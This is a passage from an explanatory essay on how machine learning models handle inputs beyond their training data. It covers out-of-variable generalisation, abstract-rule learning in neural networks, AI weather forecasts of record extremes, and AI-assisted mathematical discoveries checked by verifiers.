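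*TabFM* (2026) presents a model between these extremes. The model trained only on synthetic tables, and its weights stay fixed, but it can handle columns it has never seen if it gets enough labelled rows from the new table along with the rows it has to predict. With only four labelled rows, it averaged 51% in the comparison above.

### Two laboratories

Often nobody has labelled rows that include the new variable, and a description of it gives too little information about its effect. In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) ask what the old data can still contribute. By their definition, a method achieves *out-of-variable generalisation* if the training datasets improve its estimates in a setting whose variables, including the outcome, do not all occur together in any one of those datasets.

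In their example, laboratory A belongs to a hospital and records each patient's lifestyle (X₁), blood test (X₂) and disease (Y). Laboratory B does research and records the blood test (X₂) and genome (X₃), but not the disease. B wants to predict Y from X₂ and X₃, and can use A's model, which predicts Y from X₁ and X₂. The problem can arise without any shift in distribution, since the patients may all come from one population. It is caused by nobody having measured genome and disease in the same patient.

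Let Y be a score for how severe the disease is. With unlimited data, A's best model f_A(x₁, x₂) gives the average severity among patients with that lifestyle and blood test. B is looking for f_B(x₂, x₃), the average among patients with that blood test and those genes. If lifestyle, blood test and genes vary independently, the two functions must satisfy a condition called *marginal consistency*. For every x₂,

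average of f_A(X₁, x₂) over X₁ = average of f_B(x₂, X₃) over X₃

Both sides are the average severity among all patients with blood test x₂, so two correct models have to agree on it.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this condition is far too weak to identify f_B. For any f_B that satisfies it, and any distance R, there is another function at least R away that satisfies it too. The published proof rescales the underlying rule in two small regions, but there is a simpler way to see the point. Let μ₃ be the average of X₃, choose any number c, and define

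f_B′(x₂, x₃) = f_B(x₂, x₃) + c(x₃ − μ₃)

The added term averages to zero over x₃, so f_B′ has the same average as f_B for every blood test. Marginal consistency therefore holds for any value of c. The root-mean-square distance between the two functions is |c| times the standard deviation of X₃, so increasing |c| can make the distance arbitrarily large.

Suppose half of all patients carry a gene variant, and A's records show an average severity of 10 for some blood test. B could predict 10 for everyone, or 5 for non-carriers and 15 for carriers, or the reverse. More patients at A would make the average more precise but would not help B choose between these predictions.

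If B also started recording the disease, it could learn f_B directly. Even then, the two sets of records would not be enough to determine how lifestyle and genes interact, because a term like c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₃ − μ₃) averages to zero over either variable.

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, prove a related result without causal assumptions. If one dataset contains X and Z, and another contains Y and Z, except in degenerate cases the two together do not even determine whether X and Y tend to rise together or move in opposite directions.

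Causal knowledge can sometimes make it possible to predict how two variables are related when no dataset records both. Suppose one dataset records rain and river levels, another records river levels and flood damage, and rain causes damage only by raising the river. If the river is high after 80% of heavy rains, and damage follows 50% of high levels and 10% of low ones, then the chance of damage after heavy rain is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. Dominik Janzing's *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) suggests that the essential empirical content of a causal model may be its predictions about how to join overlapping datasets.

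The river calculation works because the shared variable lies on the path from rain to damage. In the setting that Guo and his co-authors study, the laboratories' blood test is instead a separate cause of the disease, independent of the genes. Schkoda and colleagues point out that in such a case the shared variable carries no information about how strong the missing link is.

### What the old model's errors contain

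The missing information is in the errors of A's model. A never measured its patients' genes, but the genes affected how ill those patients became, and so contributed to those errors.

Suppose 10% of patients carry a single yes-or-no variant that adds 5 points to severity, and A's model has no other source of error. The model predicts the average, which is 4.5 points too low for carriers and 0.5 too high for everyone else. If the variant lowered severity by 5 points instead, the prediction would be 4.5 points too high for carriers and 0.5 too low for everyone else.

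The mean squared error is 2.25 whether the variant is harmful or protective. B can calculate the variant's variance, 0.09, from its own records. Dividing 2.25 by 0.09 gives 25, the square of the effect, so the effect is 5 points in one direction or the other. Cubing the errors also shows the direction, because the cube of a negative number is negative. The mean cubed error (actual minus predicted) is 9 if the variant is harmful and −9 if it is protective. Dividing by the same quantity for the variant, 0.072, and taking the cube root gives an effect of 5 or −5 points.

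This works only because the variant is rare, which makes its distribution lopsided. If half of the patients carried it, A's model would be 2.5 points too high as often as 2.5 points too low, whichever way the variant acted. The cubed errors would then average to zero, so they could not be used to find the sign of the effect.

Guo and colleagues work out the case in which the effect of each cause can depend on the others:

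Y = α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ + α₃X₃ + α₄X₁X₂ + α₅X₁X₃ + α₆X₂X₃ + α₇X₁X₂X₃ + ε

Here ε is random noise. A's best model is the same formula without the noise and with μ₃ in place of X₃:

f_A(x₁, x₂) = α₃μ₃ + (α₁ + α₅μ₃)x₁ + (α₂ + α₆μ₃)x₂ + (α₄ + α₇μ₃)x₁x₂

Fitting this model gives four numbers, which is not enough to find seven unknown coefficients. Subtracting it from Y leaves the error:

Y − f_A(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁, x₂) · (X₃ − μ₃) + ε, where g(x₁, x₂) = α₃ + α₅x₁ + α₆x₂ + α₇x₁x₂

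The function g is the effect of one extra unit of X₃ on a patient with lifestyle x₁ and blood test x₂. The mean squared error is g² times the variance of X₃, plus the variance of the noise, so it mixes the effect with the noise and hides the sign. If the noise is symmetric, it drops out of the mean cubed error:

mean of (Y − f_A)³ = g³ · mean of (X₃ − μ₃)³

A can estimate the left side for each kind of patient, and B can estimate the mean of (X₃ − μ₃)³. Dividing the first by the second and taking the cube root gives g, and so α₃, α₅, α₆ and α₇. The four fitted numbers then give the rest. To make a prediction, B averages f_A(x₁, x₂) + g(x₁, x₂)(x₃ − μ₃) over the lifestyles in A's records. Adding c(x₃ − μ₃) to the true rule would leave A's averages unchanged, but it would change g by c and therefore change the skew of A's errors, so the errors can be used to determine c.

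The formula is exact when severity changes in a straight line with X₃ for given values of the other causes. For other smooth rules, Theorem 3 in the paper gives an approximation that treats the effect as straight near the average of X₃. Either way, the method depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Lifestyle, blood test and genes all cause the disease, and they vary independently of one another.
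- The noise adds to their combined effect, does not depend on them, and is symmetric.
- X₃ has a skewed distribution, which is the same among A's patients as among B's.
- No other unmeasured cause skews A's errors.

The last assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the skew in A's errors came from air pollution, while B measured a rare gene with no effect on the disease. The calculation would wrongly attribute the effect of pollution to the gene, and neither dataset would reveal the mistake. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that without knowledge of the causal graph, things can go "arbitrarily wrong".

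In simulations, they compared their method, MomentLearn, with a model trained on X₂, X₃ and Y together, which is the best B could do. They also compared it with filling in the average for whichever variable was missing, and with using X₂ alone. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over five random rules of each kind.

| Rule and noise | Trained on all three | MomentLearn | Average filled in | X₂ alone |
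|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear effects | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With interactions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| With interactions and squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Separate linear effects, skewed noise | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| With interactions, skewed noise | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

MomentLearn comes close to the best possible result when the noise is symmetric, even with squared terms, which the exact formula does not cover. With skewed noise, it loses nearly all its advantage, as the theory predicts. Results vary a lot from one random rule to the next.

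The method is less useful in practice than the table suggests. In another simulation, a model trained directly on cases with X₂, X₃ and Y caught up with MomentLearn at about 100 cases, although the researchers had given the missing variable a coefficient more than twice as large as the other two combined. A laboratory that can measure genes and disease in a few hundred people should do that instead of using MomentLearn. The one test on real data predicted the fuel economy of cars from 1974, with weight as the missing variable. MomentLearn's error was 1.09, compared with 1.46 and 1.48 for the two simple methods. But heavier cars tend to have more cylinders, and the number of cylinders was one of the other inputs, so the independence assumption fails and the theory does not explain the success.

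### Rules for items that never appeared

A much older dispute is about the same problem of untrained weights. Gary Marcus's network, which copied even numbers but failed on odd ones, had one input for each binary digit. Even numbers end in 0, so the last input was 0 in every training example and, as with the robot's ice reading, training never changed its weights. What a network learns about one input does not carry over to another, which Marcus called *training independence*. The network therefore cannot apply a rule such as "copy the digit" to an input that was never active.

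Marcus and his co-workers later played syllable patterns to seven-month-old infants. Infants who had heard patterns like "ga ti ga" (ABA) paid more attention when new syllables followed a different pattern, as in "wo fe fe" (ABB). The researchers could not get a neural network to generalise this way. If a network has a separate input for each word, every new word is in effect a new variable.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, responded by using the same weights in several places, an old technique from image recognition. On the copying task, an ordinary network got 12% of odd numbers right, while a network with the same weights at every digit position got 100%. On the syllable task, their network received three numbers for each syllable, showing whether it appeared in the first, second and third positions. In "wo fe wo", the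 numbers for "wo" are 1, 0, 1. The network applied the same detectors to every syllable, so a detector that had learned 1, 0, 1 from "ga" also worked for "wo". It classified all the new sequences correctly, while a network with separate weights got 45%, about the same as guessing.

This refutes the claim that no neural network can apply a rule to an item it has never seen. But Mitchell and Bowers chose which weights to share because they knew the rule treats all digits or all words alike. People supplied the relation between the new inputs and the old ones, as they did with the periodic features for the sine.

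In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove that ordinary fully connected networks cannot find that relation in their data, however much they get. Suppose a network must judge whether two symbols are the same, with a separate input for each symbol in each place, and C and D never occur in training. Swapping the inputs for C and D in the second place leaves the training data unchanged but turns the pair CC into CD. Training therefore cannot teach the network to tell the two pairs apart.

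Transformers compare the tokens in a text with one another, so they can detect that two tokens match even if those tokens never appeared in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer learns to label patterns of unseen symbols correctly, given enough examples with enough different symbols. Producing an unseen symbol is harder. Large transformers fail even to copy one, but adding one adjustable number to each attention head (the part that compares tokens) corrects this.

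*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports that a plain network without attention learned to complete ABA and ABB patterns by an abstract rule. This seems to contradict the proof about ordinary networks, but every token in the tests had also occurred in training, so only the combinations were new.

Variety in the training data mattered more than the network's design. To check whether a model used the rule, researchers replaced its internal representation of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often its answer changed to match. In transformers that had just learned the task, the answer changed to match 0% of the time with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

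Similar mechanisms exist in a full-sized language model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama3-70B completes ABA and ABB patterns of random tokens correctly 95% of the time after two examples. Some of its attention heads mark each token as an A or a B, others predict which of the two comes next, and a third group looks up the token for that role.

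In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus maintains that neural networks still interpolate well and extrapolate badly, and cites his 1998 experiment. He is right about networks in which each item has its own weights, but not about neural networks in general. Rocha and colleagues describe a model that learns family relations by fitting a list of numbers to each person. It can work out who is whose grandparent within the families it trained on, but it has no numbers for anyone in a new family. The same paper describes two systems, ESBN and GraIL, that apply what they learned to new items because their designers kept the identity of each item out of the part that learns the rule.

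### What a new variable can change

A new variable can affect a model that has no input for it by changing the inputs the model does have. *When Shift Happens* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts who receives food stamps in the United States. Eligibility rules differ between states and the model has no input for them, so the patterns in its data also differ from state to state.

Ice could affect the robot in the same way. When its wheels slip, the wheel sensors give one speed and the camera images another, a combination that never occurred in the dry city. The robot might then do something new, such as braking and accelerating in quick succession. Ice would cause this only through the sensor readings, so a faulty wheel sensor that produced the same readings on dry concrete would set off the same behaviour. Until the ice changes a sensor reading, the robot will drive on it exactly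 as it does on a dry street.

A robot with a language model could slow down before it slipped if someone sent it the message "the pavement is icy". Its weights would not change. It would slow down because of what the model had already learned about icy pavements in training. If the message used a local word for ice that was missing from the training text, and did not explain it, the robot would have little reason to slow down.

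## Forecasting weather more extreme than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is an unusually clean test of extrapolation because a forecast is a definite prediction that can be checked within days and compared with forecasts from physics-based models. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations hold in record-breaking storms as well as ordinary ones. AI weather models learn from past weather instead.

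Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and learns to output the state six or twelve hours later. To forecast five days ahead, it takes its own output as the next input and repeats the step. These models now often beat the best physics-based ones on average scores, and they run thousands of times faster.

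### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can learn from weaker cyclones how the strongest ones behave (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). They used FourCastNet, an early model that takes relatively little compute to train. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They removed every sample in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The removed samples made up a quarter of the data and included roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades of the hurricane scale.

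Having less training data might itself make a network fail, so the researchers made another training set of the same size by removing other samples at random. Two further sets each lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin. The researchers trained five networks on each of the five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The pressure in each of these storms fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

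| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

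Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in one day in 2023, shows the difference. The five networks trained on all the data made 255 forecasts of it, from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all of these forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. All the forecasts from the networks that had never trained on a strong cyclone showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

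The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, these networks tracked its growth for about a day, and then the predicted growth slowed sharply. When a forecast began a day after that point, the network received a tropical storm stronger than any in its training data and predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

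The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and cyclones of Category 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A forecasting centre that compared only average scores would therefore have had little reason to prefer one network to another.

In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the wind around the centre are in a known balance above the lowest layer of air. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from the successful and failed networks broke this balance by similar amounts within about 200 km of the centre. They conclude that the failed networks fell short mainly because their training data lacked comparably strong examples, and that enforcing the balance might not have helped.

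### A stronger storm, or a familiar storm in a new place

The failed networks' training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but no tropical cyclones with pressures that low. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when moisture condenses. The link between pressure and wind is also much looser outside the tropics.

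Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening for all 13 Category 5 storms there, and for 3 of them they did about as well as the networks trained on everything. About half of the strong cyclones in the data came from the Western Pacific, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks trained without them did worse on the other 10 storms because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

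Extrapolating to a stronger storm is therefore a different task from predicting a known kind of storm in a new place, which researchers call *translocation*. In translocation, the storm and the place are each familiar, and only the combination is new. Sun and colleagues were surprised that translocation worked as well as it did, because the inputs implicitly contain the location. It may help that AI weather models often scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a given wind speed reaches the network as the same number over any ocean.

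In April 2024, Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall for its region in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS. The models forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review attributes this to what the models learned from similar rain in other regions. The rain may therefore have had precedents elsewhere in their global training data.

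### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a whole year of records rather than one kind of storm. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these counted as a record. For 2020, checking twice a day, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

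A heatwave that covers a thousand cells for three days can count as several thousand records, so the records are not separate events. On average, about 220 cells were breaking a heat record at each time checked. Zhang and colleagues regard every record as out of distribution because one value lies outside its historical range. But, as with the convex hull, an input with so many values probably almost always has at least one outside its range. The records test whether a model can predict values that are new for a place and month, though some of those values will appear elsewhere in the training data.

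One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in the first few days.

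The AI forecasts underestimated how extreme heat, cold and wind records would be, and they contained too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while those of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. If a forecast stopped exactly at the old record, each further degree of heat would add a degree to its error.

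### How much of this is averaging?

Each AI model in that comparison gives a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared errors, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute errors, which favours the median, the value with half the outcomes on either side. The average and the median are rarely extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*) and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the record*) argue that averaging could explain much of the pattern without any failure to extrapolate.

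Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, the temperature in two days is normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. A perfect model of either kind predicts 38 °C, because the average and the median of a normal distribution are the same. If the same situation occurs many times, the model's average error is zero, but its predictions for the days that turn out hottest are well below the actual temperatures.

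| Days counted | Share of days | Average temperature on them | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The error grows almost in a straight line, even though this model has no cap and has made no mistake. The model also never predicts a record in this situation, although one occurs 16% of the time. Therefore, neither finding is good evidence of a cap.

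Averaging doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, and Wessel and colleagues say its errors on records are smaller because a single run does not shrink towards the average. Single runs can produce the right number of records, but if the run were another random draw from the same range of outcomes, it would still average 38 °C on the days when the real temperature happened to pass 40 °C, so it would fall short by just as much. HRES must have had better information about those days, a tendency to run hotter, or an easier test.

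HRES's advantage on temperature records seems to come partly from an easier test. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting analyses, as is usual in the field. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES was best when the HRES analyses were the reference. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the AI models' weakness on wind looks more real.

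Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast against the HRES analyses, and HRES was again more accurate. However, GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned that version on the HRES analyses for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. Its errors on that year's records therefore cannot come from never having trained on those events, so something other than extrapolation must have contributed, at least in this case.

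### Forecasts that give a range

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes, so a good one should include some forecasts of record heat even when its average stays below the record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

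Much of that gap comes from a fault that forecasters can correct. A simple statistical adjustment cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. The gap was also smaller when forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The physics-based ensemble missed 62–63% of those records and the AI ensembles missed 50–52%. Wessel and colleagues counted records relative to 1979–2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records were not new to it. The researchers write that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

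Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021 and also looked at how far the weather exceeded them. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one, using a score that penalises both missed extremes and false alarms. The AI ensembles scored 18–34% better two days ahead for heat at the old record. They scored 55–62% better for heat that exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum.

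Most of this improvement came from days when no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, and the AI ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where it did happen, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The results for cold are better evidence of extrapolation. Across 203 cases of similarly extreme cold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the events themselves, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half as large. But these cases may come from only a few cold spells.

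### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles, including FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN placed more probability near the storm's observed position than the physics-based ensemble did. It also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure better. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

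Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN on storms that reached at least hurricane strength, but nobody had removed storms of that strength from its training data. Its success therefore does not contradict the FourCastNet result, which came from networks trained without strong cyclones. Cyclone paths also depend largely on large-scale winds that are not rare, and even those networks predicted paths well.

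FGN's weak winds do not show a failure to extrapolate either, because FGN may have learned them from its first training set, ERA5, which underestimates the winds in cyclones. FGN's storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after its developers had fine-tuned it on sharper data. The relation between wind and pressure was nearly right, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data.

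Forecasters already rely on these models. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, where the storm came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to early September, the model's track forecasts had also been the most accurate of 2026, ahead of the official ones. This accuracy is valuable, but a Category 2 hurricane in the Gulf is well within the range of weather that such models train on.

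### Errors towards the familiar

The clearest evidence of failed extrapolation is still the experiment in which Sun and colleagues controlled the networks' training data. Apart from the few simulations that broke down, the networks produced plausible storms, but they forecast a Category 5 storm as roughly a Category 3, close to the strongest in their training data. Their forecasts stayed near the edge of the training data, unlike the outputs of image classifiers that drift towards a constant answer near the average.

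Those forecasts gave no warning that they might be wrong. Forecasters often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, but the five networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken, despite different starting weights and 51 versions of the starting conditions. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they all lacked examples of strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues call such forecasts false negatives, the worst kind of error for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

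A similar pull appeared in an earlier test with a warmer climate. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested AI models on the storm that struck California's Oroville Dam in 2017, using starting conditions from a simulated warmer world. Two of the models lost almost all of the difference between that world and the present one within 24 hours. However, Sun and colleagues cite a study by Rackow and others in which AI models kept fairly good short-term skill under climate change.

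*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which predicted extremes shrink towards the mean at the edge of the training data. The shrinkage in this account depends on the error that training penalises and on the training distribution, but not on the network's architecture, provided the network is large enough. If that is right, a better architecture alone would not solve the problem.

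Not every model is pulled back toward the weather in its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a rainstorm over southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

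StormGen produced 64 continuations from one hour of Harvey's rain. Their median rainfall over two river basins near Houston was 268 mm in 24 hours, compared with a reference value of 168 mm. This overestimate is an error in the opposite direction from FourCastNet's. In the withheld-storm test, the researchers had instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict that one was coming. The test also withheld combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included long storms and intense storms separately. Some other results in the paper, including a comparison with a short-range forecasting model, are constructed illustrations, not measurements, so the work needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

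Giving rare storms more weight in training cannot help with a kind of storm that never appears in the data. Both Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extreme events simulated by physics-based models. This might well improve the forecasts, but those events would then be part of the training data, and the AI models would depend on physics-based models for events they cannot extrapolate to.

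*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in climate projection, where models must predict the response to conditions no one has observed. Researchers hope to use fast AI models to simulate thousands of years of weather and count how often the worst storms occur. If a model trained on a few decades of data underestimates every storm stronger than those in the data, a longer simulation will not correct the count. An error in the estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years storm could also go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a bad hurricane forecast is obvious within a week.

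## How AI systems reach correct results that nobody had before

AI systems trained on existing work have reached correct results that were nowhere in that work, in large part because their answers could be checked. The systems combine known parts in new ways and search through many candidates, and a proof checker, test or experiment outside the model rejects the failures. A system can therefore be useful even if most of its attempts are wrong. In mathematics and computing, people can often check an answer as soon as they have it, however little it resembles earlier ones, whereas they can't check a forecast of a record storm until the storm arrives.

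### Combining known parts

Most new proofs and algorithms consist largely of old techniques. One thousand techniques form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and nobody has tried most of these combinations. A result can therefore be new even if every part of it is in the training data.

In 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two problems whose existing algorithms computer scientists had long believed to be nearly as fast as possible. One is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The proof applied a particular strategy to a construction from Don Coppersmith's 1982 work on matrix multiplication. One of the computer scientists who wrote up the proof had devised the same strategy years earlier. A student had tried it on other constructions without success,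 and no one had worked on the notes since 2023.

She then tested how much those notes helped. She gave them to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating a related conjecture, and told the models to refute the conjecture by that approach. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three tries. She tried each model only once with the notes. Her instructions also revealed that the conjecture was false and which papers to combine, so she had already done most of the searching, whereas the internal model had found the combination itself.

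Small networks often fail at combining parts. Researchers trained several network designs from scratch on two kinds of puzzle resembling ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules, and then tested them on puzzles outside the training distribution. Three standard designs failed, including a transformer, and so did a network built to represent objects separately. Another network, with a built-in assumption suited to one kind of puzzle, solved that kind almost perfectly. Its last layer was designed to be readable, and from it the researchers could see that the network had succeeded because of the built-in assumption and had not learned reusable parts.

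These failures leave open what the largest models can do. The small networks learned only from the puzzles, and in Li and Webb's experiments transformers learned an abstract rule only when their training data were varied enough. Frontier models are trained on far more varied data, and they can also write out intermediate steps, run programs and try again after a failure. The readable layer is still a reason for caution with large models, because a correct answer to a new combination is weak evidence about how a model reached it.

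### Searching with a checker

When a and b are positive whole numbers, the smallest solution to a² − Nb² = 1 is a = 3 and b = 2 for N = 2, and a = 19 and b = 6 for N = 10. In the smallest solutions for N up to 12, a is never above 19. A model that had learned from those cases would probably guess small numbers for N = 13 as well, but the smallest solution is a = 649 and b = 180.

Suppose the model proposes that pair once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone can check it by calculating that 649² is 421,201 and 13 × 180² is 421,200. A program that collects independent proposals and checks each one has a 63% chance of finding the solution within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000. Without the check, extra attempts would not help, because a program that picked the model's most frequent answer would only become more certain to pick the same wrong one.

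The model still contributes a lot. Among the million pairs of numbers up to 1,000, only this one works, so random guessing would be a hundred times slower. And if the model never proposed the right pair, checking would not find it. For this equation, a program could try b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and succeed at the 180th step, but long proofs have far too many possibilities for that.

Checking each step saves even more tries. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries. With a check after every step, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. This is the best case, because a checker can confirm that a step is valid but usually not that it leads towards the theorem.

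The checker also has to be very reliable, because a long search can find its rare mistakes as well as rare solutions. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers. In 10,000 attempts at the equation, it would accept the one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have only a 9% chance of being right.

### The minimum spanning tree

A company that wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible has to find a minimum spanning tree. Any method must look at every possible link at least once, so none can do better than *linear time*, meaning a running time proportional to the number of links. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved linear time on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. The best proven bound without randomness, from Bernard Chazelle in 2000, was larger by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5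 for any network that could physically exist.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) removed that factor by proving that linear time is possible without randomness, which had been an open problem for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

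The practical gain is small, but the result also settles the speed of an older algorithm, which Pettie and Ramachandran published in 2002. They proved that it was as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but did not know how fast that was. As long as the new algorithm uses the costs only by comparing them, as the open problem required, the 2002 algorithm must run in linear time too.

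Other researchers cited the result before the end of the month. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra helped with some of its proofs. Its authors also released computer-checkable files for their results on shortest paths.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero has real part exactly ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, this limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

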